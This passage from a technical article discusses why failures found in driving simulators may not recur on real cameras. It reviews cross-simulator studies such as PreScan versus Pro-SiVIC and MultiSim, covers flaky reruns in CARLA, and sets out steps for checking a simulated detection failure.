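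These numbers follow from the assumptions and do not describe any real simulator. Other assumptions give other results:

| Assumption | Expected real loss when the simulated loss is 3 |
|---|---|
| Independent, zero mean, equal variance | 1.5 |
| Rendering error has twice the standard deviation of the real loss | 0.6 |
| Rendering error has half the standard deviation of the real loss | 2.4 |
| Renderer adds 1 to the loss of every scene, on average | 1.0 |
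| Renderer subtracts 1 from the loss of every scene, on average | 2.0 |
| Renderer errs more on hard scenes, but the variances are equal | 1.5 |
| No rendering error, except in 1% of scenes where an artifact adds 4 | 1.6 |

The last row is probably closest to how artifacts behave, since a strange shadow is usually absent but occasionally causes a severe failure. The artifact looks harmless at a simulated loss of 3, but at a simulated loss of 4 the expected real loss drops to 0.1, because almost no scene reaches that loss without the artifact. In such a simulator, the failures with the highest simulated loss are the least likely to recur on real images.

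Real scores also differ from the illustration because many failures tie for the worst score. A missed car has an IoU of zero, however close the detector came to finding it.

### The same tests in two simulators

If two renderers make unrelated errors, a failure that appears in both is more trustworthy. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) measured how often failures carry over from one simulator to another. They tested PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians, in which a sensor finds objects near the car's path and a camera component decides whether each one is a pedestrian.

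They ran PeVi in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, on a plain straight road. A genetic algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed, and produced 400 dangerous scenarios in each simulator. The car hit the pedestrian in these scenarios, or came within 1 metre or half a second of doing so. A scenario was a failure if PeVi also did not detect the pedestrian. The team then ran each scenario in the other simulator:

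| Where the search found the scenarios | Failed there, and also in the other simulator | Passed there, but failed in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 78 of 229 (34%) | 38 of 171 (22%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 212 of 236 (90%) | 0 of 164 (0%) |

In the PreScan row, tests that failed there were only about one and a half times as likely to fail in Pro-SiVIC as tests that passed. An engineer who had only the Pro-SiVIC row would conclude that the simulators agree almost perfectly.

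Many of the disagreements come from how close the car and pedestrian got, not from the images. They no longer came dangerously close in 125 of the 400 PreScan scenarios when these were run in Pro-SiVIC, and in 124 of the 400 Pro-SiVIC scenarios when these were run in PreScan. The selection argument explains this change, because the search had picked the scenarios with the smallest distances in one simulator. Among the PreScan scenarios that stayed dangerous, PeVi missed the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC in 63% of the PreScan failures and 25% of the PreScan passes.

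The team would also have drawn different conclusions from each simulator. In PreScan, most failures happened when the car drove faster than 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, most failures depended on the pedestrian's direction and walking speed. The only pattern common to both was that PeVi failed in every scenario where the car drove at 72 km/h or faster.

Borg and colleagues compared individual detection failures, which few studies do, but only between two simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They ran no physical tests, so they couldn't tell which was closer to reality. PreScan's pedestrian was a man who swung his arms, while Pro-SiVIC's was a woman who ran like a sprinter. The team suggests that the simulators' movement and sensor models may explain the different results.

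In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) asked whether agreement between two simulators predicts failures on a third platform. They tested steering networks, not detectors, on generated roads in BeamNG and Udacity, a pair they called "digital siblings". They grouped the roads by number of bends and sharpest curve, and calculated how often the car left its lane in each group. They then multiplied the two simulators' failure rates to get a joint prediction, which is high only if both rates are high. On roads with three bends and one particular curvature, the car left its lane in Udacity but not in BeamNG, so the joint prediction was zero. The car also stayed in its lane on those roads on the third platform.

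The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and would be roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for guessing here. Averaged over the six networks, it was 0.60 for the two simulators together, 0.58 for BeamNG alone and 0.50 for Udacity alone. Combining the simulators was only slightly better than using BeamNG alone. It mainly protects a team that doesn't know which of its simulators is worse.

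The third platform was a simulated copy of the Donkey Car, so the results do not show whether agreement predicts failures in the physical car. Biagiola and colleagues defend the choice with an earlier finding that the networks' steering angles had similar distributions in the copy and in reality, but similar distributions do not imply that the same roads cause failures in both.

In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) present MultiSim, a search tool that runs each road in two simulators and favours roads on which both give similar results. They reran each failure five times in simulators that the search had not used, and counted it as valid only if it occurred every time. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% for searches in one simulator. Part of that gap comes from the test, because failures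 from a single simulator had to recur in two others, while MultiSim's had to recur in only one.

The average also combines very different rates. When BeamNG and Donkey agreed on a failure, it was valid 99% of the time for one steering network and 25% of the time for another. The team checked these failures in Udacity, which runs on the same game engine as Donkey, so even the 99% figure does not come from a fully independent check. Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators is a true defect, and ran no physical tests. They had also made the three simulators look alike, with an asphalt road, green grass and sunshine, and trained the networks on images from all of them.

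### Identical reruns with different results

A simulator can produce different results from the same scenario. Chance and colleagues ran identical scenarios repeatedly in CARLA and found that, under some conditions, the path of a car or pedestrian deviated from the average by up to 59 centimetres. A shift that large can bring a pedestrian out from behind a parked van, so the detector may miss her in one run and find her in the next. The deviation stayed within 1 centimetre only when the computer was at most 75% busy and the run stopped at the first collision between vehicles.

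The same simulation can give different results from run to run because processors schedule parallel tasks in a different order and many engines adjust the length of each physics step to the time the last image took to render. Chance and colleagues point out that rounding errors, a popular explanation, repeat exactly if the program, the hardware and the order of execution stay the same. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) adds another possible cause, the extra processing that makes rendered images look better.

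Estimates of how often this changes a test result vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA to be potentially flaky, meaning that the same test may pass or fail. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), the share was 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failure, and the researchers discarded those tests. The studies used different scenarios and rules, so neither figure is a general rate.

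Lambertenghi and colleagues treat this randomness as separate from the gap between simulation and reality. A simulator could produce identical images on every run and still render every mug inaccurately.

### Checking a simulated failure

A team can check a failure in five steps, starting with the cheapest:

| Step | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Render the same scene again, about ten times | A chance event in the engine | An artifact that appears every time |
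| Run the detector on easy scenes from the same renderer | A detector that cannot handle this renderer's images at all | An artifact limited to one material, shadow or 3D model |
| Render the same scene with a different renderer | An artifact specific to the first renderer | An artifact that both renderers share |
| Vary texture and light slightly | A failure that depends on one exact pattern of pixels | An artifact present in every variation |
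| Find or take real photographs | A false alarm for this type of scene | A different cause behind the same error |

To rerun a test, the team should render the image again, because running the detector again on the saved file only tests the detector. If the detector fails in all ten of ten reruns, the team can be 95% confident that it fails on at least 74% of renders of that scene. Five failures in five reruns support a lower bound of only 55%. Reruns help little against artifacts that appear in every render. Suppose that in the illustration above, a fifth of the rendering error's variance is random from run to run. A scene whose loss still averages 3 after many reruns then has an expected real loss of 1.7 instead of 1.5.

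The team should test the renderer on easy scenes that use the same 3D model, weather and time of day as the failure, with the object close, upright and fully visible. If the detector finds nearly all such objects in photographs but misses many in the renderings, the team should change the renderer before going further. This check would have exposed the failures in MuJoCo within minutes. Even if the detector passes, the failure may come from something the easy scenes lack, such as two overlapping shadows.

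To check whether a failure comes from the renderer, the team can render the same scene in a second simulator, or in a slower and more accurate mode of the same engine. It has to copy the positions of the camera and every object and render a still image. Otherwise, the objects will end up in different positions in the two renderings, as they did between PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and the comparison will mix differences in movement with differences in appearance. If the failure disappears, the team knows that the renderer matters, but not which renderer is right. To find out, it can run both on a few scenes for which it has real photographs.

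If the failure appears in both renderers, the agreement is weaker evidence of a real failure the more they have in common. In the illustration, if two renderers with unrelated errors both give a loss of 3, the expected real loss is 2.0. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is 1.6, barely more than with one renderer alone. Errors are likely to be correlated if both renderers load the same 3D car with the same textures, run on the same engine, or draw windows without reflections.

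The team can change the car's colour, swap the road texture, turn the sun by a few degrees or move the camera by a centimetre, and count how many of, say, 50 variations still fail. A failure that persists in most of them probably depends on the layout of the scene, which a photograph can share. A failure that disappears will be hard to reproduce, so it belongs further down the list. It isn't necessarily an artifact of the renderer, though, because detectors can also change their output after a tiny camera movement in real images.

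**Real images.** The first four steps can only raise or lower a failure's priority for this step. The team can search labelled data sets for matching photographs, or stage the scene with a parked car. It should include scenes that the detector passed in simulation, for the reasons given at the start. A failure on a real image shows that the problem isn't limited to the renderer. To learn whether the cause is the same, the team would have to change the suspected cause in both the rendered and the real scene and see whether the detector recovers each time.

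### Real failures that a clean renderer hides

Filters that remove false alarms can also remove real faults. If the detector fails in one renderer and passes in a second, the second renderer's images may be too clean to trigger a real fault. Of the 116 PreScan scenarios that failed in Pro-SiVIC, 38 had passed in PreScan, so a team that required failures in both would have dropped about a third of them. In MultiSim's tests of one steering network, searching with BeamNG and Udacity together found significantly fewer valid failures than searching with either simulator alone for the same time.

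The selection illustration has the same problem. About 36% of the scenes with a real loss above 2 have a simulated loss below 2, because the rendering error made them easier for the detector. A more thorough search in the same simulator won't find these failures, because they pass in simulation.

Other failures are missing because the simulator does not draw their cause. Borg and colleagues removed the pedestrian's shadow and the buildings along the road to make their two simulators comparable. This was sensible for their purpose, but no search in those scenes could have shown PeVi missing a pedestrian in a building's shadow. Most engines also leave out dirt on the lens, spray from the car ahead and low sun shining into the camera unless someone adds them. The model car's idealised depth sensor hid real failures in the same way.

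Randomness can hide failures too. A scene that fails in 30% of runs still passes three runs in a row 34% of the time, so rerunning scenes that only just passed is as important as rerunning failures.

To look for scenes that pass in simulation but fail on a real camera, a team can add blur, noise, glare or overexposure to rendered images that the detector handled well, then search for photographs of the scenes that now fail. This only covers causes that someone thought of. To cover the rest, the team needs photographs matching a random sample of the scenes that passed in simulation. If the detector finds every object in 60 independent photographs from this sample, the real failure rate among all simulated passes is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. If 9,500 scenes passed, more than 400 could still fail on real images.
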